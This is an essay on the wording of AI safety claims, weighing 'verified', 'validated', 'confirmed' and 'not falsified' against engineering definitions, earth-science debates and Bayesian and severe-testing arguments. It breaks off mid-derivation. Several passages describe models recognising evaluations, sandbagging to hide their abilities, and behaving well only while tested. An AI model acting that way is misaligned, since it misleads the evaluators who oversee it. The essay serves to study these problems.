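# Honest words for confidence in AI behavioural predictions and safety claims

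## What AI safety tests and arguments produce

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, test each major new model and publish a report on what they found. The report usually contains safety claims, which are published statements that a model, or a safeguard on it, keeps some risk within bounds. Developers, outside evaluators and lawmakers phrase these claims using a small set of words, such as "validated" or "verified" for a model, "adequate" for its safeguards and "low" for the remaining risk. Most of these words had settled uses in engineering, auditing or the philosophy of science before anyone applied them to AI, and most also have looser everyday uses. Readers' confidence in a claim that uses one of these words should depend on what the tests and arguments behind it can show.

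### Tests and the documents built on them

An evaluation is a planned test of an AI model's capabilities or propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model may be able to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen but decline nearly every time someone asks. Ability also varies with circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". These conditions include the tools and instructions testers supply. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability, for instance by rewording a request, connecting the model to other software, or training it further on examples of the task.

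Developers look for dangerous capabilities partly because they have promised to add safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another threshold concerns the automation of AI research, and one way to cross it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. No single test score can settle whether models have that ability, so someone has to weigh many results and argue for a judgement.

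Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a further complication because it may change the model's behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models transcripts of AI conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

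The results reach the public in several kinds of document. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving test results and the reasons for release. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a new model. Its first under the current version of its policy, in February 2026, assessed a few catastrophic risks by considering the models' capabilities alongside the safeguards around them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. These documents can overlap, and Anthropic notes that its risk reports share much of their content with system cards. More important for the choice of words, a single document of any of these kinds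 can move from test results to a release decision within a page.

### Four statements that one word can cover

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people can get its new model to give a particular harmful answer, such as working instructions for a poison gas. Testers make 3,000 attempts, each independent of the others, and all of them fail. The developer then plans a release and expects 10 million similar requests. Such a gap in scale is not unusual. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. Treating the requests as similar is a simplification, since real users may ask in ways no tester thought of. Jones and colleagues make the same simplification to isolate the effect of scale.

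The developer observed that 3,000 attempts produced no harmful answer. This is a statement about the past, and it can be wrong only if the attempts were badly recorded or graded.

The claim that the model resists requests of this kind is already an inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this step as *M(F) ∧ A → I*, meaning that measurements *M* on a set of models *F*, together with assumptions *A*, yield an inference *I*. Without the assumptions, the measurements don't support the inference. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three assumptions that any safety evaluation needs. There must be enough attempts to detect a difference that matters for safety, the attempts must represent what the model will meet in use, and the model's resistance must extend beyond the specific prompts in the test, so that a pass is evidence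 of a safety property rather than of having learned to pass.

These assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Image-recognition models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. The old scores therefore supported claims about which model was better more strongly than claims about how good any model was, and most safety claims are of the second kind.

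A forecast that few or none of the 10 million requests will succeed in deployment goes further still. It depends on the model, how many people ask and how often they try. Jones and colleagues found that prompts that seem ineffective often have a small but real chance of producing the harmful output if someone repeats them enough, so a tendency too weak to appear in a test can still appear in use. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the broader finding that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

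Forecasts have an advantage over claims about a model's inner dispositions because they can eventually be checked against what happens. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a procedure for making and checking such forecasts. Researchers take the openings of real conversations with a model already in service, have the candidate model write the next reply, look for misbehaviour in the replies, and estimate how common each kind will be. If the developer releases the model, the researchers repeat the measurement on its actual traffic and compare the results with their estimates. The method covers only one reply at a time, so it may miss problems that build up over a long exchange.

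A forecast of a model's behaviour does not settle whether to release it. Two companies could agree that a model will give the harmful answer ten times in 10 million requests and disagree about whether that is tolerable. Anthropic's policy treats the release decision separately from the forecast. It requires a risk report to explain whether the company believes that the benefits justify the risks, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for developers to state their overall conclusion about a model's capability or risk level and, separately, how that conclusion affected decisions such as deployment.

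A developer could attach "validated" to any of the four.

| Statement | In the example | What "validated" could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | None of 3,000 attempts drew out the harmful answer | Someone re-read the replies and found no grading errors |
| Inference about the model | The model resists requests of this kind | Separate evidence shows that the test measures such resistance |
| Forecast for deployment | Few or none of 10 million requests will succeed | Earlier forecasts made in the same way matched what happened in use |
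| Decision | The release goes ahead | The responsible people judged the model fit for its intended use |

The sentence "we validated the safeguard before release" could be truthful in each of these senses, and a reader couldn't tell which one the developer meant. Some senses also take much more work to establish than others. Re-reading 3,000 replies is clerical work, while building a record of successful forecasts takes several releases. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt an account from educational and psychological testing in which validity is a property of how a score is interpreted or used, never of the test itself. On that account, a phrase like "a validated test" is incomplete until someone adds what the score is supposed to support.

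### Why presence is easier to show than absence

A single harmful reply among the 3,000 would have proved that testers could draw one out, but 3,000 failures don't prove that they couldn't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) made this point early on about AI capabilities, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that when a model completes a task, testers know for certain that it can do at least that much. When it fails, they have no principled way to tell whether they drew out its full ability. More training, better supporting software or a new way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success, so the test sets a lower bound on the model's ability but no upper bound.

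On CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. In Project Naptime, Google researchers gave the same model different supporting software, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and 100 percent when it could try repeatedly. The first test had understated what the model could do. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter on evaluation, explains that a failed test alone does not show whether the model lacks the ability or the testers did not manage to bring it out.

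A model may also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared models that underperformed on purpose, and another team had to tell them apart from ordinary ones. In the opening phase, the second team read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It misclassified all but one of the models. The underperforming models were artificial cases, built to hide their ability until someone supplied a password, so the result is evidence that concealment can defeat testers, but not that released models conceal anything.

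It is debatable how far the asymmetry extends. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) cites an argument by Che and colleagues that testers who alter a model's internals get closer to an upper-bound estimate of its ability than testers who only ask it questions. Barnett and Thiergart had already partly agreed. They write that further training may expose hidden skills where people can supply examples of the task, though nobody can supply examples of a skill that no person has. They also accept that testers checking for human misuse need only be better at drawing out a model's abilities than the people who might misuse it. If testers with privileged access and plenty of time cannot get the harmful answer, that is some reason to think an amateur with neither will also fail. They think current evaluations fall short even of this standard. Their concession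 still matters for wording, because evidence could support "testers with these advantages did not succeed" much more easily than "the model cannot do it".

The same difficulty is more serious when testing propensities. Testers sometimes place a model in a staged situation where it could do harm and appears to be unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart point out that bad behaviour in such a test reveals a problem, but good behaviour is never robust evidence that the model is safe, since it may have recognised the staging. The poison-gas example mixes claims about propensity and capability. A model that refuses 3,000 times may still know the answer, in which case the test is evidence about its refusals, not its knowledge.

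According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The developers took this precaution without having shown that the models would give such help.

### The candidate words and the disagreements over them

Engineers use "verified" to mean shown to meet a written specification, and "validated" to mean shown to meet the needs of a stated intended use. In ordinary English, "verified" means shown to be true and "validated" means shown to be sound. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the terms as engineers do, grouping validation with defining a system's purpose and verification with checking whether the system works as specified. Philosophers of science call a claim "confirmed"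 when evidence makes it more probable, though most people would take the word to mean established. A claim is "not falsified" if it passed a test that could have shown it false. "Adequate for purpose" means good enough, by a named standard, for a named use only. "Assured" comes from safety engineering and auditing. Auditors may express reasonable assurance or, after much less work, limited assurance. Graded expressions, from "low risk" to a stated probability, give a degree rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

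Each of these has serious defenders, who disagree about three things. One is how readers understand the words. A defender of "validated" can point to its engineering definition, and a critic can answer that few people who read the word in a system card or a news story will ever see that definition. How those readers understand the word is a factual question that the definition can't settle.

Another question is whether developers' evidence supports the wording, even if everyone accepts its technical sense. Validation for a stated use requires someone to state the use and then gather evidence about it. A company might choose the right word but lack the tests to support it, or have good evidence and describe it badly.

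The remaining disagreement concerns the law. GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that developers' voluntary safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Language that companies first chose for themselves is therefore now closely connected to legal duties. If a statute punishes false statements, a cautious lawyer may prefer a vague word that nobody can prove wrong to an exact, more informative one. A statute that demands a definite finding may instead push the lawyer to express more confidence than the tests support.

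## The case for and against "verified" and "validated"

### The engineering definitions

The main argument for "verified" and "validated" is that engineers have defined both terms in writing. Electropedia is the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its *verification* entry defines the term as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Its *validation* (2024) entry begins with the same words, but the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application". According to notes to the entries, verification gives confidence that the engineers built the system correctly, and validation that they built the correct system.

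Many industries share the definition of validation. The IEC took it from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, an international vocabulary of quality management. The European Union's railway agency (ERA) has the same sentence in its glossary entry *Validation*, taken from a railway standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the definition to AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which quotes it and makes being "valid and reliable" a necessary condition for a trustworthy AI system. ISO has since replaced the edition that NIST quotes. The new edition modifies some definitions, according to the foreword of ISO's *Quality management* (2026), so a developer who relies on the standard meaning should name the edition.

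NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, uses "evaluation" broadly, for any documented way of determining whether something meets a set of criteria. It treats verification and validation as evaluations with particular goals, and testing as one of many evaluation methods. In its examples, a software provider seeks verification that its AI system meets a client's specifications, and an organisation buying an AI system validates that it meets its own business needs. A system could pass verification but fail validation if the client's specifications didn't match the client's needs.

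The same thing can happen with a safeguard. Suppose a developer specifies that a filter must block every request containing a phrase from a certain list. Engineers can test every phrase, and the filter may meet its specification. But people who want the harmful answer can reword their requests, so the filter may still fail to do what the developer wanted. An engineer would call this filter verified but not validated, a distinction that the words "tested" and "safe" can't express.

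Both words also commit the speaker to having a document that other people can ask to see. In the engineering sense, a developer who has verified a model must have a specification, and one who has validated it must have a statement of its intended use. Critics can then argue that the specification is too weak or the intended use too narrow, whereas they have much less to dispute if the developer only calls the model safe.

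### What the words would mean for 3,000 failed attempts

In the poison-gas example, all 3,000 attempts failed. Whether the developer has verified anything depends on the specification. If the specification requires only that the model give no harmful answer in this test, the developer has verified that the model meets it, though that result would matter to few people outside the company.

A more useful specification might require that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeed. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance that all 3,000 attempts would fail is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The developer could therefore say that it had verified the requirement at the customary 95 percent confidence level. However, a model that barely met this requirement would give nearly 10,000 harmful answers in 10 million similar requests. If the specification requires that the model never give the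 harmful answer, no number of failed attempts can verify it.

To say "validated", the developer would have to name a use, such as a public chat service, and decide what that use demands. Suppose the service can tolerate one harmful answer per million requests. Reaching the same level of confidence would take about 3 million failed attempts, a thousand times as many as the testers made. The attempts would also have to resemble what real users will ask. Electropedia allows validation under simulated conditions, so tests before release can count, but someone has to show that the simulation is close enough.

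Validation is particularly awkward for developers of general-purpose models. NIST says it requires knowledge of the use, the context and the users' needs. A developer knows its model well but is unlikely to know what resellers, service providers and end users will do with it. End users know their own requirements but lack the developer's technical insight. A company might therefore validate a model for a service it runs itself, but calling a model "validated" without naming a use would be an incomplete claim in the engineering sense. The claim may also need a date, because NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound, given that AI systems and their surroundings change.

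By late 2026, NIST had not settled how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation for AI. That August, it had asked for public comment on how to define them in a draft framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

### Formal verification

There is one kind of claim about AI for which "verified" is right even in the everyday sense of "shown to be true". A neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and it is possible to prove things about functions. Take a toy network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, that computes

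*h₁* = max(0, 2*x* − *y*)

*h₂* = max(0, *x* + *y*)

*z* = *h₁* − *h₂*

and approves a request whenever *z* is above zero. Suppose the specification says that the decision must not change while *x* stays between 0.9 and 1.1 and *y* stays between −0.1 and 0.1. Within that range, 2*x* − *y* is never below 1.7, so neither is *h₁*. Similarly, *x* + *y* is never above 1.2, so neither is *h₂*. It follows that *z* is at least 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5, and the network approves the request at every point in the range. There are infinitely many such points, so no series of tests could have covered them all.

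Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of this kind in *Reluplex* (2017) for networks from a prototype system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units, compared with two in the toy network.

Larger networks are much harder to verify. The bound of 0.5 above is loose, since the true minimum of *z* is 0.7. The calculation combined the lowest *h₁*, which occurs at *x* = 0.9, with the highest *h₂*, which occurs at *x* = 1.1, but *x* cannot be both. This slack tends to build up from layer to layer until the bounds are too wide to prove anything useful. More exact methods avoid it by splitting the problem into cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with network size. NIST wrote in 2025 that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable".

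The toy proof establishes that the network's decision stays the same throughout the range, but not that approval is the right decision, that the inputs will stay within the range once the network is in use, or that the measurements of *x* and *y* are accurate. For a language model, the specification is also a serious obstacle. One might hope to prove that a model never produces a particular string of characters, but instructions for making a poison gas can take countless forms, and nobody has a formula that separates all of them from an ordinary chemistry lesson. NIST says more generally that people can't define some requirements precisely enough for verification.

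David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach uses a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings (the world model) and another of which effects are acceptable (the safety specification). A verifier then produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee. In some versions, the AI system proposes a plan with a proof that the plan is acceptable, and a much simpler program checks the proof before the plan is carried out, so nobody has to analyse the network.

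The obvious difficulty is the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argued that proofs concern symbols and not the physical world, and that nobody has descriptions of the world complete enough to support strong guarantees against the more serious threats. Supporters can reply that a narrow task, such as controlling one industrial machine, needs only a narrow world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. The approach remains a research agenda, and companies that publish safety claims about large language models have no such proofs to cite. If they did, "verified" would still need a qualification, because the proof would be only as good as the world model and the specification behind it.

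### The objection from the earth sciences

The best-known attack on these words came from work on groundwater and nuclear waste. In the early 1990s the United States was considering burying highly radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and scientists were using computer simulations to predict how the waste might spread. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, objected to the growing habit of calling these simulations verified or validated.

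They start from the Latin root of "verify", which means "true". Calling a model verified implies that someone has shown it to be true, and they argue that this is possible only in a closed system, where every component is independently established and known to be correct. Mathematics and formal logic are closed systems, so their objection doesn't apply to a proof like the one about the toy network. A groundwater simulation is open because it depends on the porosity of rock, which nobody has measured everywhere, and on many assumptions about chemistry and scale.

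Such a simulation can match the observations and still be incorrect. Oreskes and colleagues illustrate this with an example. Someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." A visitor who finds the speaker at home the next day, revising the paper, can't conclude that it is raining. Similarly, a match with the data doesn't show that a model is correct, because several different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel each other out.

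They also cite evidence that this happens. In a review of five cases where researchers went back to check groundwater models' predictions, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. In several cases the modellers had tuned them to records too short to show the full range of natural conditions. Five cases is a small sample, but people had fitted these models to real data.

Some hydrologists tuned a model on one part of their data, checked it against the rest, and called the check "verification". According to Oreskes and colleagues, the models almost always needed more tuning after the check, so the verification had failed and become another round of tuning. An AI developer that kept adjusting a safeguard until it passed a fixed set of prompts, and then called it verified on those prompts, would be open to the same criticism.

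Oreskes and colleagues object to "validated" for a different reason. They accept that the word need not mean "true" and can suggest legitimacy, as in a valid contract or argument. They think it might suit a general-purpose computer program with no detectable flaws, but not the program's results for a particular site, because these also depend on the input data and assumptions. However, official definitions were much stronger. The US Department of Energy defined validation as the determination that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", which Oreskes and colleagues consider impossible to establish even in theory.

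Oreskes and colleagues have two further objections to both words. The words imply an either-or result, when typically some of the data agree with a model's predictions and some do not. They are also affirmative, which encourages modellers to claim success. The researchers had never seen a paper in which modellers wrote that the data invalidated their model. They also found one group that described the first step of validation as developing a strategy for demonstrating compliance with regulations.

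This evidence of bias is anecdotal, since it comes from the authors' reading rather than a systematic count. Nordstrom (2012), in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, had a similar impression after years of work related to nuclear waste. Agencies paid consultants to validate models, and Nordstrom doubted that a consultant with a large contract would report that the job was impossible. Nordstrom also suspected that the same consultants could have invalidated the models if the agencies had asked them to.

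Oreskes and colleagues called for neutral language. They suggested describing how precisely and accurately a model fits the observations, or rating its performance as excellent, good, fair or poor, because such terms invite people to ask about the context. They preferred "confirmed" for agreement between predictions and observations, and considered confirmation a matter of degree.

### Whether the objection applies to AI

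Oreskes and colleagues wrote that "no doubt" the same was true of many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models. They gave no argument for this, and the comparison with AI needs some care. A groundwater model represents the water under the ground, but a language model is itself the thing that people will use. Testers can watch what it does, so when 3,000 attempts fail, they don't have to ask whether the model they tested resembles a separate, real one.

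In a safety test, though, the 3,000 attempts represent 10 million future requests. If the assumptions connecting the two are wrong, the test may give a reassuring result for reasons unrelated to safety in use. Even if the network is a closed system once its developer has fixed its parameters, the network and its users together form an open one. The objection therefore applies to the step from test to deployment, not to what the testers observed.

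Making a test more realistic helps less than one might expect. Oreskes, in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, later described a "complexity paradox". As modellers add more natural processes, a model becomes more realistic, but it becomes harder to know whether tests of it are meaningful. Each addition raises questions about how to measure it and how it interacts with the rest of the model. AI testers face a similar problem when they add software tools, long conversations or simulated colleagues to a test. Oreskes also stresses that an open model is not necessarily a bad one. Even a highly open model or safety test can be good.

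### The replies

The fullest defence of "validated" came from ecology. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, defined a validated model as one that is acceptable for its intended use because it meets specified performance requirements. Such a model need not be true, or even the best available, so Rykiel argued that the critics had attacked a claim that validation does not require.

A model can therefore be validated and still be scientifically wrong. Rykiel separates operational validation, which concerns how well a model's output performs, from conceptual validity, which concerns the theory inside it. Good predictions don't require correct mechanisms. Operational validation would suit AI developers, who often can't explain why a model refuses a request but can count how often it does. But people who don't know why something works have little basis for saying when it will stop working.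 Rykiel accepts that a change of context requires a new validation. A model of plant growth on Mount Saint Helens, validated for ordinary years, might not apply after an eruption. Similarly, a language model could need a new validation after someone discovers a new way around its safeguards.

In response to the either-or objection, Rykiel accepts that validation gives a yes-or-no result but points out that the criterion can be statistical. For instance, Rykiel proposes a convention that a model's most important outputs should fall within the 95 percent confidence interval 75 percent of the time. A reader who knows this criterion learns a good deal from hearing that a model met it. People deciding whether to use a model also eventually need a yes or a no, and rating it "fair" or "good" would only postpone the decision about what is acceptable.

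Rykiel also doubts the proposed substitutes. The dictionary Rykiel consulted lists "confirm", "corroborate", "validate" and "verify" as synonyms, so "confirmed" is no safer for a reader who takes words in their ordinary sense. Rykiel also asks what neutral term ecologists could use in place of "succession", their word for one plant community giving way to another, and suggests that it may be better to educate the audience. The point about synonyms is a good one, but it also weakens Rykiel's own position, because if ordinary readers take all these words to mean roughly "shown to be true", a technical definition of "validated" won't reach them unless someone puts it in front of them.

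Defenders can add that dropping "verified" and "validated" would lose the distinction between meeting a specification and serving a purpose. "The filter performed well" could describe a filter that blocked every phrase on its list but stopped hardly anyone. That would be a loss for engineers talking to each other, although a developer writing a public document could say both things in full.

Nordstrom reviewed the dispute in 2012 and was not persuaded by the defence. Official bodies had tried to repair their definitions, which Nordstrom thought made things worse. In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency required a validated model to give a good representation of "the actual processes" in a real system. By 2007 it described validation as a process of determining whether a representation was adequate, and acknowledged a controversy about how far anyone could achieve it. But people ordinarily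 think of validation as something that happens once, after which the thing is valid. Nordstrom argued that the more the agency improved its definition, the further it moved from that ordinary meaning, and that it would be easier to abandon the word.

According to Nordstrom, specialists at a meeting for the US Department of Energy in Denver had already agreed in July 1994 to stop using "validation". The most popular substitute was "confidence-building". This hardly seems an improvement, since it describes the confidence modellers hope to create in their audience and leaves out the evidence that would justify it.

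### Which criticisms survive

The two sides disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Rykiel concedes that calling a model validated is misleading unless one states its purpose, the criteria it met and the context in which the claim holds. He adds that ecological modellers seldom specified the criteria or the context. For general audiences, he recommends reporting measures of performance instead of simply declaring a model valid, which is very close to the neutral language the critics wanted.

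Defining "validated" carefully answers the complaint that it means "true", and publishing the criterion answers most of the complaint about either-or results. A definition helps less with "verified" because the word's ordinary meaning is so strong, but "verified" is accurate for a proof, or for a full check against a specification the reader can see.

Even with this definition, a developer needs good evidence that its test resembles the intended use before it can infer deployment behaviour from the results. If that evidence is weak, the developer has not validated its model, however carefully it has defined the word.

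A definition also doesn't settle who chooses the criterion. The hydrologist C. F. Tsang suggested that modellers might have to relax a performance criterion if the data were too uncertain for any model to meet it. Oreskes and colleagues ask who would then decide what was acceptable. An AI company that writes its own specification, runs the test and announces the result could relax its criterion in the same way without telling anyone. Whether a model is good enough for a use is a separate judgement, and people outside the company may reasonably want a say in it.

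Defining "validated" does not remove the pressure to report positive findings either. A company could report that a safeguard was "invalidated", which Rykiel treats as a normal outcome of testing, but it has obvious reasons to publish only the successes. Readers would be better protected if developers stated the criterion before the test and reported every safeguard that failed it.

For the poison-gas example, an honest version of the claim might be that testers made 3,000 independent attempts in a simulation of the company's chat service, that none succeeded, and that this meets a requirement, set beforehand, of fewer than one success in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. A developer could add "validated for the chat service" if it also showed that the requirement was strict enough for the service and the simulation close enough to real use. The word would then tell readers little they didn't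 already know. Without those details, it would make readers more confident than the 3,000 attempts justify.

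## What "confirmed" and "not falsified" say about a passed test

Oreskes and colleagues preferred "confirmed" to "verified" and "validated" because evidence can confirm a claim to varying degrees. But "confirmed" has two technical meanings, and a result can satisfy one without satisfying the other. "Not falsified" is more modest because it means only that a claim survived a test. Either term would be accurate for the 3,000 failed attempts in the poison-gas example, but neither indicates how an unsafe model would have done in the same test.

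### Carnap's two senses

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recognised that the verb "to confirm" is ambiguous. In 1962 he distinguished "firmness", which is how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, from "increase in firmness", which is how much the evidence raised that probability (quoted in Fitelson, *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) states both senses of "confirmed" as inequalities, where *P*(*h*) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and *P*(*h* | *e*) is its probability afterwards. In the first sense, the evidence confirms the hypothesis if *P*(*h* | *e*) is above one half or some stricter threshold. In the second, it does so if *P*(*h* | *e*) is greater than *P*(*h*), even if both are tiny.

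A hypothesis can be confirmed in the first sense, because it is highly probable, even when the evidence counts against it in the second sense by making it less probable. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, gives the example of a suitcase that sets off an airport alarm. The alarm makes it slightly less likely that the suitcase is free of weapons, but so few suitcases contain weapons that this one is still almost certainly free of them.

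Most philosophers who work on confirmation now use the second sense. Readers of a system card are more likely to assume the first sense or the stronger everyday one.

### The same pass with two different tests

Suppose that a model has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe before anyone tests it. Safe models pass the test 99 percent of the time, with the remaining 1 percent due to mistakes in grading. Unsafe models pass 20 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is unsafe after it passes:

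*P*(unsafe | pass) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.020 / 0.911 ≈ 2.2 percent

Of 1,000 such models, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe. Twenty of the unsafe models and 891 of the safe ones pass, so 20 of the 911 models that pass are unsafe.

Now suppose that unsafe models can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so that 95 percent of them pass. Of the 986 models that pass, 95 are unsafe, so a model that passes has a 9.6 percent chance of being unsafe.

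Both results confirm that the model is safe, in both of Carnap's senses. The first test raises the probability of safety from 90 percent to 97.8 percent, and the second raises it from 90 percent to 90.4 percent, all well above one half. But the first test removes nearly four-fifths of the original doubt, and the second removes less than a twentieth of it. A developer could truthfully write "testing confirmed the model's safety" after either test.

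Of the 14 models that fail the second test, 5 are unsafe and 9 are safe models that the graders misjudged. A model that fails is therefore still 64 percent likely to be safe, so if the threshold is one half, failing also confirms safety in the firmness sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A forensic psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse as confirming the father's guilt, but would also have taken a denial as confirming it, on the theory that violence had frightened the child into silence. In the increase sense, opposite results can't both confirm a claim, because if one makes it more probable, the other must make it less probable. A developer who says "confirmed" should at least mean that the test could have lowered its confidence.

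Nobody knows whether 10 percent is the right starting figure, because nobody has counted the unsafe models in a large population of similar ones. A reader who started at 50 percent would end at 17 percent after the first test alone, or at 49 percent after the second alone. Developers can instead report how much more often safe models pass than unsafe ones, a ratio that people with different starting points can all use. It is about 5 for the first test and 1.04 for the second.

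*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates such ratios for a run of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, in which the model gives no harmful answers. This clean run is about 14 times as likely at a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 200 as at 1 in 100, but only 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000. Passing a safety test is therefore useful evidence, but a clean run of a given size confirms less when the harm is rarer.

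In the increase sense, evidence can also confirm claims that nobody tested. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being safe on chemistry and, independently, a 90 percent chance of being safe on biology, so the chance of both is 81 percent. If it passes the first test above on chemistry alone, the chance of both rises to 88 percent. The test has then "confirmed" that the model is safe on both, although it included no biology questions. Many philosophers accept this consequence and add that the test did nothing to confirm the biological half by itself. Mayo still finds it unacceptable to call the combined claim confirmed, and asks whether a successful trial of a diabetes drug should confirm that both the drug and a certain artificial knee work. For safety claims, the practical answer is to report each risk separately, because readers can't tell from a summary sentence covering several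 risks which ones the evidence concerned.

### The case for "not falsified"

Karl Popper rejected attempts to measure how probable evidence makes a theory. He thought scientists propose bold conjectures and then look for their flaws. He called a theory "corroborated" if it had survived severe tests, and insisted that evidence could corroborate a theory only if it came from "sincere efforts to overthrow" it, because people who look for agreement will usually find some.

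"Not falsified" has several advantages as a description of a passed safety test. It doesn't require a starting probability. It describes a past result, so nobody should take it as a promise. It also prompts readers to ask what would have counted as falsification, whereas "validated" and "confirmed" suggest the matter is settled. Oreskes and colleagues object to "validated" partly because it is affirmative, which "not falsified" hardly is.

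A claim can also be "not falsified" because the test was easy. A developer could send its model 3,000 blunt requests for poison-gas instructions, which almost any model trained to refuse would turn down, and truthfully report that the claim of safety was not falsified. Some of Popper's followers hold that it is reasonable to adopt the claim that best survives criticism, and Mayo (2006) similarly objects that this claim may still have faced very little criticism.

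If a method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement with a claim, whether or not the claim was true, the agreement is not evidence. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". One of Mayo's examples is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, which offered cancer patients chemotherapy chosen by a statistical model. The researchers were supposed to check the model on data they had held back, but a whistleblower reported that they had kept only the samples that fitted best and removed more than half of the original ones. The model's predictions were not falsified at Duke because this check had almost no ability to falsify them. When researchers at another centre kept the held-back data properly separate, the model predicted no better than chance.

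Popper's requirement of sincerity doesn't solve the problem, since a sincere tester may have poor tools. Mayo replaces it with a property of the test called severity, which is the probability that the test would have exposed a claim's error if the claim were false. A claim passes a severe test if the results agree with it and this probability is very high. Mayo (2004) applies this to the absence of errors. If a test would very probably have detected an error if it were present, and did not detect it, that is a good indication that the error is absent.

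Severity also matters when developers can defend a claim after it fails a test. A prediction usually rests on many assumptions, any of which could be wrong when it fails, so one contrary observation may not refute a claim as it does in the simplest version of Popper's account. If a model gives a harmful answer, its developer might say that the grader was too strict, that errors made the answer useless, or that no real user would ask in that way. Each reply may be correct. But if the developer would have found some such reply to any harmful answer, no result could have counted against the claim, and passing the test means little. Deciding in advance what counts as a failure rules out many of these replies.

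A Bayesian can object that severity doesn't tell decision-makers how likely a model is to be unsafe, which they need to know. Suppose that 90 percent of models of a certain kind are unsafe, and that a model of this kind passes the first test above, which catches 80 percent of unsafe models. The chance that this model is unsafe is still 65 percent. Mayo accepts that finding out which claims are probable is a different goal from finding out which have been well tested. Physicists, for example, thought the Higgs particle probable long before they had tested for it well. A company deciding whether to release a model has to consider both, but a published account of a test can describe its severity without first settling how suspicious of the model people should have been before the test.

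### The bound from zero failures

For repeated attempts, severity is easy to calculate. From here on, a "failure" means that the model gave the harmful answer. If it does so at a rate *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean run would be. To find the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time, set

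(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

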